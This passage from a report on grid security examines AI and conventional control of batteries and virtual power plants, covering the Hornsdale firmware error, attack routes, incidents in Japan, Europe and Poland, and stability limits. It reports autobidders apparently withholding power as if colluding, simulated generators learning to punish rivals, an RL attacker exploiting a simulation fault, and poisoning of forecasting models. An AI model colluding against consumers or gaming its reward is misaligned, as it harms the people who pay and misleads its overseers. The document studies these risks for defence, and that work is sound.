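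Batteries with the same software tend to make similar bids, but that alone is weak evidence of collusion. Two batteries with the same forecast of a shortage will both raise their prices, even if each is maximising only its own owner's profit. Eschenbaum therefore took power that a battery had priced too high to sell, lowered its price to the market level, and recalculated the auction. This gives the change in the owner's profit, Δ*O*, and the change in profit for batteries with the same software but different owners, Δ*P*. Holding the power back makes sense if, on average,

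Δ*O* + *λ*Δ*P* ≤ 0

where *λ* is the weight that the bids place on the other owners' profits. Suppose selling more power would earn the owner $500 but cost the others $800 by lowering the price. An independent owner, with *λ* = 0, would sell. Holding back makes sense only if *λ* is at least 500/800, or 0.625.

For the evening peak, Eschenbaum estimated a *λ* close to 1, as if the batteries belonged to one company. The effect appeared where a supplier's share of the battery capacity priced near the market level was between about 30% and 70%. There was no sign of it below 30%, and above 70% there were too few separate owners to test. Eschenbaum also tried 500 comparison groups of batteries with different software, and none explained the withheld power as well. The estimated cost to consumers is A$5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids stay the same.

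This evidence comes from a deployed system, but the software may not have learned to hold power back. Its designers' choices could have led to the same behaviour, and the bids are consistent with either explanation.

RenewEconomy's *It’s been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms* gives several reasons not to worry about collusion. Owners still set their own limits, many have different contracts and goals, and a battery that stops colluding can make more money. Autobidders also let new companies compete with established generators without paying for a team of traders. This last point is strong, and consumers may well gain more from that competition than they lose from withheld power. The argument that batteries can profit by not colluding is weaker, because Eschenbaum's batteries passed up this kind of profit. Eschenbaum also suggests that owners rarely override the software because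 the bids are so complex.

Regulators are concerned about the safe operation of the power system as well as prices. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the market's rules, warns that self-learning bidders could seek profit by pushing the system to its operating limits. In a consultation that began in March, the Australian Energy Regulator (2026) asked the industry how it uses AI in bidding.

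### A wrong setting at Hornsdale

A controller with a good forecast and a sensible objective can still commit to something its equipment cannot deliver. This happened at the Hornsdale Power Reserve, then a 100 MW battery in South Australia. The fault was one wrong number in the battery's firmware, so this was a failure of conventional automation, not of learned control.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (2022) sets out facts that both sides accepted. The market operator paid Hornsdale to stand ready to inject or absorb power automatically if a sudden failure elsewhere disturbed the grid's frequency. The size of the response depended on the battery's droop, which is a percentage in this case. It is the change in frequency, as a share of the normal 50 Hz, that moves the battery from zero to full power. The agreed droop was 1.7%,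 or 0.85 Hz. If the response starts at 49.85 Hz, the lower edge of the normal range, the battery's output in megawatts at a lower frequency *f* is

*P* = 100 × (49.85 − *f*) / (50 × droop)

At 49.5 Hz this gives 41 MW, the amount that Hornsdale had registered.

On 23 July 2019, Tesla, which helped operate and maintain the battery, installed a firmware update that changed the droop to 3.7%. With that setting, the formula gives only 19 MW at 49.5 Hz, or 46% of the registered amount, which matches the court's figures. The battery would not have reached 41 MW until the frequency fell to 49.09 Hz, just above the 49 Hz at which customers are likely to lose power.

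Nobody tested the battery's response after the update. The owner's compliance programme reviewed performance only after major disturbances, and the first one to reveal the problem came 78 days after the update, when Kogan Creek Power Station in Queensland shut down unexpectedly on 9 October. Hornsdale could supply no more than 46% of the fast response it had offered. The market operator analysed the event and told the owner what it had found on 12 November. Tesla corrected the setting two days later.

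By then, the battery had failed to comply with 185,738 instructions, about 94% of those it received. Almost all of them only required it to be ready, which is why the fault went unnoticed for so long. The court accepted that the breaches were inadvertent and caused no actual loss, and imposed a penalty of A$900,000. The owner had already repaid A$3.4 million of the A$6.4 million it received for the service during those months. Announcing the penalty, the Australian Energy Regulator (2022) stressed that the market operator depends on accurate offers to stabilise the grid. Neoen Australia's managing director blamed a defective firmware upgrade (Energy-Storage.news, *Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services*, 2022).

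This was a flawed decision rather than bad luck, because a test after the update would have exposed the fault. The owner has since tightened its firmware update procedure, increased real-time monitoring, and begun checking the battery's frequency response at least weekly. An AI controller working from the same records would have made the same offers, since the records still gave a droop of 1.7%. Measurements discussed later show that incorrect records of a network's layout can cause similar trouble, even for a gate meant to block unsafe commands.

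### Many devices moving together

Hornsdale's wrong setting removed 22 MW of the grid's expected support at 49.5 Hz. A mistake that affects many plants at once can have a far larger effect. On 19 August 2025, a company that supplies forecasts for Australian wind and solar farms updated its software, and the update wrongly set the forecasts for 34 plants to zero. The result was a generation surplus of about 1,550 MW, according to the market operator's account quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (2025).

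The surplus arose because the market software used those forecasts to schedule the plants at zero output, but many kept generating at nearly their previous level. Frequency rose to 50.21 Hz, above the normal limit of 50.15 Hz, and took about 19 minutes to return to the normal range. WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025) explains that the supplier withdrew its forecasts and the operator's system then automatically switched to the operator's own. Neither account mentions AI, but a learned forecaster serving dozens of plants would create the same dependence on one supplier, and a VPP platform may serve thousands of homes.

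Devices can also disturb a grid by acting at the same time, even when each is working correctly. Suppose 20,000 home batteries are charging at 5 kW each when the electricity price jumps, and all of them switch to discharging at 5 kW. Each battery's contribution changes by 10 kW, so together they shift the grid's balance by 200 MW at once. Each decision is sensible for the household, but the grid may not be able to absorb the combined change so quickly.

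If each battery instead waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, about 2,000 switch every minute and the balance shifts by about 20 MW a minute. With so many batteries, this rate varies little by chance. The number that switch in a given minute has a standard deviation of about 42, or 0.4 MW. The delay gives other power sources time to adjust, but they still have to offset the full 200 MW change.

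A short random delay before devices restart may do little to prevent a rebound peak, the surge in consumption when a demand-response event ends. Suppose 10,000 air conditioners each draw 3 kW while running and normally run half the time, for an average load of 15 MW. After two hours switched off, every house is warm, so all the air conditioners run continuously and the load reaches 30 MW. If the houses take an hour to cool, spreading the restarts over ten minutes barely lowers the peak. The platform would have to restart the air conditioners in groups over a longer period. Few measurements of rebounds from VPPs seem to be public, so their usual size is uncertain.

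In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require car chargers, by default, to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging or change their charging rate. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum delay to be changed remotely. The rules took effect on 30 June 2022.

The delay is useful because the same regulations require most chargers to come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks, defined as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. These defaults keep cars off the grid at busy times, but could make many of them start charging at 10 p.m. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW did so, load would jump by 700 MW. A random delay of up to ten minutes would limit the increase to 70 MW a minute, and one of up to half an hour to about 23 MW a minute.

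Owners can cancel the delay, and it does not apply while a charger is providing what the regulations call response services. A charger that has to help stabilise the grid within seconds cannot wait ten minutes. These services need another way to avoid a sudden jump, such as a droop setting that increases the response gradually as frequency moves further from normal.

Because the delay is in the charger, it works whether the command comes from a timer, an optimiser or a learned policy. Shared software may still cause devices to act alike without a common command. Eschenbaum found that Australian batteries with the same autobidder made similar bids and revised them at similar times. The similarity increased after July 2025, when a reform made public how much energy the batteries in each region held. The reform also helped batteries save energy for hours of shortage, so withholding the data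 would have a drawback.

### Whether rule-based controllers are any safer

Much of this evidence involves no AI, and a reader could reasonably object that rule-based controllers fail in the same ways. Hornsdale's droop was a fixed rule with the wrong number, and human traders can withhold power too. She et al. list further weaknesses of conventional microgrid control. Its parameters may be unavailable or inaccurate, customers' behaviour is hard to model, and existing controllers may stop working properly as inverters make the grid respond faster. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning can reduce these problems by adjusting a policy in response to how the actual microgrid behaves.

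At Hornsdale, however, a short program that compared the battery's measured response with the droop formula could have detected the change in droop when frequency left its normal range. The owner had neither this check nor a model trained on the measured response, which might also have detected the change but would not have been necessary.

Machine learning also makes some failures harder to foresee. An engineer can read a rule such as "discharge when the price exceeds 30 cents" and know what it will do at any price. A neural network has to be tested, and nobody can test every combination of weather, prices and battery charge. Language-model agents can make errors that a simple timer cannot. Jonah and colleagues' agent, for example, explained a deadline correctly and then set a schedule that missed it. Staff who rely on a controller may be slow to question it.

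A conventional bidding program withholds power from the market only if its rules or objective lead it to, and an investigator can read both. In simulations by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, generators learned to punish and forgive, though their only instruction was to increase profit. The Australian Energy Market Commission warns that AI's lack of transparency can make such behaviour harder to monitor.

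Retraining adds a risk much like the one at Hornsdale, where an untested update changed how the battery behaved. A retrained model can respond differently in conditions that the previous tests covered. If an operator retrains every month, a test of January's model is only weak evidence of how February's will behave.

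## How an attacker could reach the data and commands, and what incidents show

Every attack in the earlier sections requires enough access to change the controller's measurements, its training data, the model itself or the commands sent to devices. A customer who games a baseline already has this access, but anyone else has to gain it. In most of the experiments, the attacker is assumed to have it, so real incidents are better evidence of how hard it is to get and what intruders do with it.

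### Four routes and the number of devices each reaches

An attacker can break into a single device, a manufacturer's cloud, the aggregator's platform, or a company that supplies the platform with software or data.

| Route | Devices within reach | Failures it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Single device | One, or a few on the same network | False readings from that device |
| Manufacturer's cloud | Every connected device of that make, across many VPPs | False readings and forged commands on a large scale |
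| Aggregator's platform | Every device in one VPP | Forged commands, poisoned training data or a tampered model |
| Software or data supplier | Every platform that uses the supplier | False forecasts or a tampered update |

A home solar system typically generates 5 to 15 kW, according to *SUN:DOWN* (2025), a study of solar equipment by the security company Forescout. *Tigo Energy Cloud Connect Advanced*, a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a flaw in a solar controller that could let an attacker disrupt production and interfere with safety mechanisms. Full control of one system is serious for the household, but losing one home would barely affect a VPP. To control 200 MW of 5 kW batteries by breaking into them individually, an attacker would have to compromise 40,000, although software can repeat the same attack on every exposed device with the same flaw.

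A manufacturer's cloud can reach far more. Security Affairs reports that Solarman, a Chinese company, monitors 195 GW of solar capacity, about a tenth of the world's total, across 190 countries. An intruder in such a cloud could falsify the telemetry it passes on, even without being able to control the equipment.

Aggregators' platforms are usually smaller. One of the largest, Kraken, connects to more than 500,000 devices and manages 2 GW, according to Enlit. Latief (2025) reports in *1KOMMA5° announces 500MW virtual power plant capacity milestone* that the German company has 500 MW of flexible capacity in a VPP run by software called Heartbeat AI, which optimises more than 50,000 systems. It is unclear from the product's name which decisions a learned model makes. An intruder on such a platform might reach the training archive and the model as well as the commands.

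An attack through a supplier is the hardest kind to see from inside a VPP. In 2020, intruders added malicious code to updates for SolarWinds Orion, a widely used network-management program, and SolarWinds signed the updates as genuine. The attackers got into nine US federal agencies and 100 private companies, according to Culler and colleagues. Attackers could reach VPPs through a forecasting service in the same way. The Australian software update set the forecasts for 34 wind and solar plants to zero by accident, but someone who had broken into that supplier could have done it on purpose.

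### The link between the platform and the grid operator

Culler and colleagues single out the connections between a VPP platform and the utility or grid operator as high-consequence routes. The platform receives requests and market signals over these connections and sends back telemetry and offers of capacity.

A forged request could change the output of the whole fleet without the attacker breaking into a single battery. The platform would divide it among thousands of homes as it would a genuine request, and every device would receive a properly authenticated command. A false message to the grid operator could be just as harmful. Suppose a VPP has only 20 MW left for the evening, but the operator receives an altered offer of 100 MW and decides not to start a gas plant. The grid is then 80 MW short that evening, even though every battery and the AI controller have worked correctly. How much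 this shortfall matters depends on the size of the grid.

A large manufacturer's cloud could expose more capacity to an attacker than the platform's link. But false readings from that cloud mainly mislead the controllers that use them, while a false message on the platform's link can also mislead the people and software balancing the grid. The link may also give an intruder a way into the utility's own systems. Culler and colleagues consider such an attack difficult because it typically requires access to authenticated systems, but they think sophisticated attackers could carry it out with known techniques. They recommend engineering these links to fail safely instead of treating them as routine software connections.

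### What researchers have demonstrated

The clearest demonstration on a deployed VPP platform took place in Britain in July 2024, when the security researcher Ryan Castellucci told GivEnergy, a maker of home batteries, that the encryption protecting its programming interface was weak. Users' software identified itself with digital passes, which the company signed with a secret key so that its servers could recognise forgeries. A single key protected all the systems, and it was short enough for a computer to work out. Castellucci used it to create administrator credentials that could reach about 60,000 solar and battery systems in 40,000 homes, or roughly 200 MW, according to Culler and colleagues. That is about ten times the capacity of an average North American VPP.

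Culler and colleagues list the case as a breach but report no effect on the batteries. The company responded by upgrading the key and tightening its access controls. The weakness was in an ordinary login system, not in an AI controller.

Forescout tested products from six leading inverter manufacturers and disclosed 46 new flaws in 2025. Of these, 45 were in products from Sungrow and Growatt, and one was in a web portal run by SMA. The researchers found no significant weaknesses in the other three manufacturers' products, but had limited time to look. They reported no attacks that used the new flaws, and the manufacturers have since fixed them.

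The flaws differed in how much control they gave. At Growatt, an attacker could take over customers' accounts and change their inverters' settings through weaknesses in the cloud alone. At Sungrow, an attacker would have had to combine weaknesses in several components, including the communication device that connects an inverter to the internet. Forescout cautions that flaws in cloud portals do not automatically give full control of the inverters behind them. It also describes, but did not test, how an attacker could use hijacked inverters to destabilise a grid. Andreas Ulbig, a researcher at RWTH Aachen University cited by Security Affairs, doubts that it would be easy to coordinate enough attacks to trigger a grid's safety measures.

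In Forescout's catalogue of earlier solar vulnerabilities, 38% of cases affected monitors and 25% affected cloud services, while only 15% affected inverters directly. This is a problem for an AI controller because monitors and cloud services carry the telemetry it relies on. DIVD, a Dutch institute that looks for security flaws, reported in 2024 that every solar or charging system it had investigated had a serious flaw. DIVD may have picked systems that looked weak, so the result does not mean that every product on the market is equally exposed.

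### What attackers have done

Some intruders have taken over energy equipment to commit crimes unrelated to electricity. In May 2024, malware took over about 800 remote monitoring devices at solar sites in Japan, and criminals used them to steal money through internet banking. The sites were not damaged and their performance did not change, according to pv magazine's *What happens when malware hits PV systems* (2024). The devices were SolarView Compact monitors made by Contec, which had been releasing security fixes since 2021, but many owners had not installed them. In late 2022, the security company Trend Micro (2024) had already seen signs of attacks on the same product's flaws, or scans for them, on decoy systems it runs to attract intruders.

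Culler and colleagues write that the attackers could have gone on to attack the plants. They could plausibly have falsified the readings, since they controlled the monitors. Whether they could have changed the power output would depend on what else each monitor could reach. None of these accounts describes an AI controller at the sites, but a hijacked monitor gives an attacker the access that false data injection requires.

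In September 2024, a hacktivist group called Just Evil claimed to have reached the solar monitoring dashboards of 22 clients of the Lithuanian energy company Ignitis, including two hospitals. Forescout cites a public report that the group got in with valid passwords stolen by malware on customers' computers or phones. With those passwords, the group would not have needed a flaw in Sungrow's cloud, where the dashboards ran.

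Other attacks have cut communication with power plants. In March 2019, an attacker repeatedly restarted a US company's firewall over 12 hours. This left the company unable to monitor 500 MW of wind and solar power, though generation continued. Forescout says it is still unclear whether the attacker meant to target the grid.

The same thing happened on a larger scale on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. Intruders entered the management network of a satellite internet service and sent legitimate commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). The wind-turbine manufacturer Enercon used the service to monitor and maintain 5,800 turbines with a combined capacity of 11 GW. Enercon said in a statement published by Evwind that the turbines were in central Europe, although they are often described as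 German.

The turbines kept generating in automatic mode. Enercon could no longer reset them remotely after a fault and had to send a team, but grid operators could still reduce their output. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency therefore expected no effect on grid stability. Reconnecting more than 95% of the affected turbines took about eight weeks, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. The attack disabled modems and did not deceive any controller, with or without AI.

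The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, describes an attack intended to damage energy equipment. On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, the attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They got in through remote-access systems that did not require a second form of identification, and much of the equipment inside still had its default passwords. They then disabled the conventional controllers through which grid operators supervised the farms.

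The operators lost contact with the farms, but electricity generation continued. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to create a risk of interruption. But losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. On the same day, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data at a large heat and power plant.

At a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attackers did cause a physical effect by stopping the steam turbine and the water-treatment system. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, explains how they crossed from a wind farm into a private mobile network run by a grid operator, and from there into the plant. The staff responded quickly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The attackers again targeted conventional industrial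 controllers, and AI had no known role.

The mobile network was separate from the public internet, but it was configured so that any device on it could contact any other. CERT Polska found this setup was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. An attacker who gets into one poorly protected site can therefore reach many others, so counting only one exposed device for the single-device route may be a large underestimate.

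Investigators disagree about who carried out the December attacks. CERT Polska attributed them to a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them, with moderate confidence, to Sandworm, another Russian state-sponsored group (The Hacker News, 2026).

### The missing case of a deceived AI controller

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of poisoned training data or a deceived AI controller in a microgrid or VPP. Culler and colleagues do not list one either, but their list has only five incidents and covers energy security in general, so it is weak evidence that no such case exists. Switchgear Magazine describes a hacker who manipulated the power output of a VPP's devices, but it does not name the VPP, give a date or mention AI. Without a first-hand account, the story is not enough to confirm an attack.

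The gap may exist because attackers have easier options. The simulated attack on a microgrid battery described earlier required detailed knowledge of the target, whereas the attackers in Poland used default passwords to disable much of their targets' equipment. Anyone who wants a quick, visible failure would probably choose the easier method. If this explanation is right, attacks on models could become more common as companies close the easier routes.

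The other explanation is that nobody recognises such attacks when they happen. Even when a turbine stopped at the smaller Polish plant, where maintenance was under way, the staff first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska treated the stoppage as a possible attack only because it knew of the other attacks that day, and the analysis then took more than three months. The staff had restored the damaged controllers from backups to shorten the outage, which erased the controllers' logs.

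A poisoned forecasting model would be even harder to notice. If it underestimated demand on a hot day, the operator would probably blame the weather, retrain the model and report nothing. To distinguish poisoning from an ordinary forecasting error later, an investigator would need the exact inputs, the training data and the model version behind each decision.

The first explanation has more direct support because it fits what attackers are known to have done, but it applies better to sabotage than to fraud. Someone who wants to profit from false prices or inflated payments has good reason to keep the grid running and stay hidden, so incident reports are most likely to miss such cases. The lack of a confirmed case therefore does not justify assuming that the rate is close to zero.

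### AI and the cost of finding flaws

AI can also help attackers who never touch an AI controller, by searching software for flaws. This should make flaws easier to find, but the 2026 reports on energy incidents and solar equipment do not measure how much easier. Attackers would still find it easier to use default passwords or stolen credentials, and help with finding flaws would have made little difference to much of the damage in Poland.

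Defenders can use the same tools, so the effect depends partly on how quickly a fix reaches the equipment. A cloud service can be fixed faster because customers don't have to do anything. GivEnergy, for example, could protect about 60,000 systems by replacing one key on its own servers.

Devices at solar sites and in homes are harder to fix. In September 2026, Contec reported three more flaws in the SolarView Compact and released new firmware, according to JVN's *Multiple vulnerabilities in SolarView Compact* (2026). The firmware protects only sites that install it, and the monitors hijacked in 2024 had missed fixes for up to three years.

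Some devices may never receive a fix. In late 2024, the security company Pen Test Partners found other flaws in GivEnergy's home batteries that could let an attacker into a customer's home network or disrupt the battery. GivEnergy changed its guidance for new installations but refused to fix the problem for existing customers, and has since become insolvent.

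## When a wrong decision causes extra cost, and when it causes instability

A wrong command to a fleet of batteries may only waste money, or it may threaten the grid itself. This is true whether the command comes from an intruder or from an AI controller's own mistake. Inefficiency is the cost of the chosen action minus the cost of the best action given the truth:

inefficiency = *C*(*a*, *s*) − min over *b* of *C*(*b*, *s*)

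where *C* is cost, *a* is the chosen action, *s* is the actual conditions and *b* is any action that was available. Suppose a microgrid expects a cloudy day and buys 2 MWh overnight for $100 to fill its battery. The day turns out sunny, and its solar panels could have filled the battery for nothing. The inefficiency is $100, even if the forecast was the best available and buying was a sensible decision.

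A grid is unstable when it does not settle by itself after a disturbance. If a generator fails on a stable grid, frequency dips, other sources raise their output, and frequency levels off. On an unstable grid, frequency or voltage keeps moving away from normal, or swings more and more widely, until protective devices disconnect equipment.

Extra cost usually grows with the size of the error and stops when someone corrects the schedule. The manipulated price forecasts described earlier, for example, only raised factories' electricity bills. Instability begins only when an error passes a threshold, so an error just below it may do almost no harm while a slightly larger one causes a blackout.

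### Voltage outside its limits on one street

Voltage on a street can go outside its permitted range without causing either inefficiency or instability. When homes at the far end of a cable send power back towards the substation, the voltage at their end rises by approximately

Δ*V*/*V* = (*R*·*P* + *X*·*Q*)/*V*²

where *P* and *Q* are the active and reactive power that the homes send, *R* is the cable's resistance and *X* is its reactance, the opposition to alternating current that comes from the cable's magnetic field.

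If a controller sets 20 batteries at the far end of a 400-volt cable with a resistance of 0.1 ohms to export 5 kW each, the voltage there rises by 0.1 × 100,000/400², or 6.25%, which is a violation where the limit is 5%. But the voltage stays at that level while the batteries export and returns to normal when they stop, so the grid is stable. Exporting at full power may also be the cheapest schedule, in which case the decision adds no cost.

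The violation still matters because high voltage can damage equipment or make inverters disconnect. On this street, disconnections would correct the violation by reducing exports, which would lower the voltage. The inverters could also lower it by absorbing reactive power, which makes *Q* negative. If the cable's reactance is 0.08 ohms, absorbing 50 kvar (the unit of reactive power) reduces the voltage rise to 3.75%.

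False data can cause reactive power control to disrupt grid voltage. Musleh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity challenges in renewable-dominated power grids addressing vulnerabilities and resilience strategies*, simulated such an attack on renewable plants with conventional controls. The voltage immediately moved more than 10% from its nominal value and stayed there. They warn that a large enough attack could disconnect equipment and start cascading failures.

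### Enough power to matter

A wrong command can destabilise a grid if it affects enough power, it acts faster than the grid's controls can correct it, the devices can physically carry it out, and local protection does not stop it.

How much power is enough depends on the grid's inertia. Spinning generators store energy in their rotors, and the inertia constant *H* is the number of seconds for which that energy could supply the grid's full rated capacity *S*. The stored energy is therefore *H* × *S*. It varies with the square of the rotors' speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it. If the rotors have to make up a power imbalance Δ*P*, frequency initially changes at the rate

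d*f*/d*t* = Δ*P*·*f*₀/(2·*H*·*S*)

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency.

If an islanded microgrid with a capacity of 1 MVA (roughly 1 MW) and an inertia constant of 1 second loses 0.2 MW of supply, its frequency falls from 50 Hz at 0.2 × 50/(2 × 1 × 1), or 5 Hz per second. It would reach 49 Hz, where European grids start to disconnect customers, in 0.2 seconds.

Now suppose a 300 GVA system with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 3 GW. Frequency falls at 3 × 50/(2 × 4 × 300), or about 0.06 Hz per second, and would take 16 seconds to reach 49 Hz even if nothing responded. The loss is 15,000 times as large as the island's, but frequency falls one-eightieth as fast.

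Suddenly losing an average North American VPP of 19 MW would make frequency on the larger system fall at only 0.0004 Hz per second. This is the best objection to the first premise, because few AI controllers are likely to control enough power to disturb a large grid. A mistake by one would normally cause only extra cost, or a voltage problem in one neighbourhood.

A manufacturer's cloud can reach far more devices than one VPP. The consultancy DNV produced *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025) for SolarPower Europe, a trade association. According to Euronews (2025), the study concluded that an attack on 3 GW of generation could have serious implications for Europe's grid, and that more than a dozen manufacturers each control significantly more than that. Forescout cites earlier research that estimated it would take 4.5 GW to bring European frequency down to 49 Hz. Experts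 cited by DW think an attacker would need 6 to 10 GW to have a serious impact.

These estimates differ partly because they describe different outcomes. Continental Europe keeps about 3 GW of fast reserves, enough to cover the sudden loss of two large nuclear units. A loss of 3 GW would use up those reserves but would not necessarily cut off any customers.

In May 2026, the security research site Reversemode (2026) described flaws in inverters from several large European manufacturers, including Siemens, Ingeteam and Fimer. The flaws affect tens of thousands of inverters with a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts, well above all three estimates. An attacker would still have to take control of several gigawatts of this capacity and coordinate its output.

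A microgrid needs no such fleet. In the simulated restoration described earlier, a gap of 22 kW was enough to make one stage fail.

### Faster than the grid can correct

The two frequency calculations leave out the grid's response. Suppose batteries on the island have 0.5 MW to spare and follow a droop rule that adds 0.1 MW for every 0.1 Hz that frequency falls. They replace the missing 0.2 MW once frequency has fallen by 0.2 Hz, so the frequency settles at 49.8 Hz. Secondary control can then bring it back to 50 Hz.

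The batteries also have to respond quickly. If they react after 0.02 seconds, frequency has fallen by 0.1 Hz and soon settles. If they react after 0.1 seconds, it has fallen by 0.5 Hz, and the batteries are always responding to an outdated reading, so they keep adding power after the shortage is over, push frequency too high and then overcorrect.

In this simple model, the droop rule pushes frequency back at 25 Hz per second for each hertz of deviation. The swings fade only if the delay is shorter than π/(2 × 25), or 0.063 seconds. The exact limit would differ on a real island, because batteries respond gradually and some loads help damp the swings. Even so, a droop setting that lets fast batteries limit a likely collapse to a brief dip can make frequency unstable if the batteries are slower.

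The WattSmart home batteries can respond within three seconds. In that time, frequency on the 300 GVA system would fall by about 0.2 Hz. If frequency on the island kept falling at its initial rate, it would drop by 15 Hz, so the island would have collapsed long before the batteries responded.

Musleh and colleagues found a similar contrast between strong and weak grids when they simulated false data in the active power control of renewable plants. Frequency stayed fairly steady on a strong grid, but the same attack on a weak grid caused large oscillations and a frequency drop that could trigger protective devices.

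Most AI controllers plan minutes or hours ahead, whereas droop acts locally within fractions of a second. A slow decision can still take effect suddenly if it makes thousands of batteries switch at once, as described earlier. A wrong command may also weaken droop's correction by changing its settings.

Prasad and colleagues tested this in their simulated transmission grid by reversing the droop of individual inverters, so that each one reduced its output when frequency fell. This increased the frequency deviations. The effect depended heavily on location: reversing one of the ten inverters had a far larger effect than reversing any of the others, while reversing another had almost no effect.

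An attacker trained by reinforcement learning switched between inverters to score almost twice as high as the best fixed attack, but it did so partly by exploiting a numerical fault in the simulation. The inverters themselves used conventional droop control.

### Within the devices' physical abilities

A device cannot carry out every command it receives. Forescout's figure of 4.5 GW is less than 2% of Europe's roughly 270 GW of solar capacity, but this assumes the panels are at full output. On an overcast afternoon, with panels at 10% of capacity, an attacker would need to control 45 GW, or about 17% of the total, for the same effect. At night, switching off solar panels would have no effect on the power balance.

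Air conditioners have the opposite limit, since most are already running on the hottest afternoons and cannot add much demand. These limits are a strong objection to estimates that add up the rated power of every connected device.

The objection is weaker for batteries because a partly charged battery can switch from full charging to full discharging at any time of day. Even with 1 kWh left, it can deliver 5 kW for 12 minutes, and frequency can collapse within seconds. A low charge therefore does little to prevent a sudden disturbance, though it limits how much the battery can earn or lose over an evening.

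Engineers can also program limits on each device's output, but commands that stay within every limit can still make the grid unstable, because stability depends on how the devices interact.

### Oscillation between inverters

An inverter measures the voltage at its terminals and adjusts its current many times a second. On a weak grid, that current noticeably changes the voltage, so the inverter partly responds to its own effect. The size of this feedback depends on the inverter's admittance *Y*, which is how much its current changes when the voltage changes, and on the grid's impedance *Z*, which is how much the voltage changes when the current changes. Their product,

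*L* = *Z*·*Y*

gives the size and timing of the voltage change that comes back after one trip around the loop. If that change is in step with the original one and at least as large, the swings keep growing.

A weak grid has a high impedance, which strengthens the feedback. An inverter's admittance depends on how much power it delivers or absorbs. A dispatch command can therefore move an inverter from a stable operating point to an unstable one without changing its control settings.

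*Admittance-Guided Inverter Dispatch Command Manipulation Attack* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a five-inverter microgrid. The inverters' control software ran on real processors, while a real-time simulator simulated the power circuits. The microgrid had no AI controller, and the attacker used a neural network only to analyse the inverters.

One false dispatch command, within normal limits, started a sustained oscillation in about 1.2 seconds and moved frequency more than 1 Hz from normal. The command targeted an inverter rated at only 10 kVA, on a microgrid with 180 kVA in total. The researchers changed the command gradually to rule out a sudden shock as the cause. So even a gradual wrong command can cause instability if the oscillation grows faster than anyone can correct it.

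In the same experiment, Zhen and colleagues found the most destabilising command for each of four inverters and tried them one at a time. Only one made the microgrid unstable, so an attacker who picked an inverter at random would probably have failed. Their stability index, which is negative when the system is unstable, was 0.902 in normal operation. The successful command lowered it to −0.875, and the other three lowered it to between 0.127 and 0.499.

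For this comparison, the researchers also bypassed the protective devices and limiters to observe the growing swings. The comparison therefore shows which commands are destabilising, but not how much damage they would do on a microgrid with working protection. Zhen and colleagues describe the attacker's assumed access as an upper bound, since it included both the dispatch commands and some of the inverters' internal settings.

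An AI controller might choose an unstable operating point even without an attack. A cost-minimising policy that checks only the limits of each device would not rule such a point out. How often this happens is unknown and would depend on the microgrid's design. Zhen and colleagues recommend checking how commands affect stability as well as whether they stay within fixed limits.

### Local protection and the dispute over household loads

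Researchers disagree most about whether protection systems would stop a large disturbance. Much of the debate is about attacks that switch internet-connected household appliances on or off, not about AI controllers, but a faulty VPP command could cause the same kind of sudden change in demand.

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) found that such attacks could cause blackouts in simulation. In a small model of a western North American grid, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, a rise of only 1%, equivalent to about 210,000 air conditioners, set off 263 line failures and cut off 86% of demand. The paper also calculated the extra cost when demand rises without causing instability. If no lines failed and frequency stayed normal, a 5% rise at peak hours could increase generation costs by 20%.

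Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, argued that the earlier simulations had left out important protection. One example is under-frequency load shedding, which automatically disconnects blocks of customers when frequency falls too far. The earlier work also treated overloaded lines as failing at once, although real lines can carry a moderate overload for some time. Huang and colleagues included both effects in a simulation of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes:

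| Sudden change in demand | Response of automatic protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | None | Frequency settled at about 59.88 Hz instead of 60 Hz |
| 10% rise | Disconnected 5% of demand | Frequency stopped falling and no further lines were overloaded |
| 30% rise | Disconnected 25% of demand | Regions drifted to different frequencies, but there was no blackout |
| 30% fall | Disconnected 25% of generation | Frequency returned to nearly 60 Hz |

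The 10% rise would require control of more than eight million air conditioners. In that case and in the 30% cases, the grid did not settle by itself. Protection had to disconnect customers or generators, which prevented a much larger blackout.

The two groups disagree most about the 1% rise. Operators of large grids normally follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any single major component. To meet it, Texas keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 MW. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish model did not satisfy the N-1 rule. Their objection is convincing, because a grid that collapses after a 1% rise in demand would probably also collapse after losing a large power plant.

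The more reassuring results from Huang and colleagues depend on the assumptions that protective devices work as intended and that the change in demand is spread evenly across the grid. They acknowledge that wrongly configured protection has contributed to past blackouts.

*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) tested the assumption about even spreading by simulating attacks on a 39-node model of the New England grid. Evenly spread attacks rarely caused a blackout, which agrees with the 2019 results. Attacks concentrated on the areas with the weakest voltage succeeded much more often and needed fewer devices.

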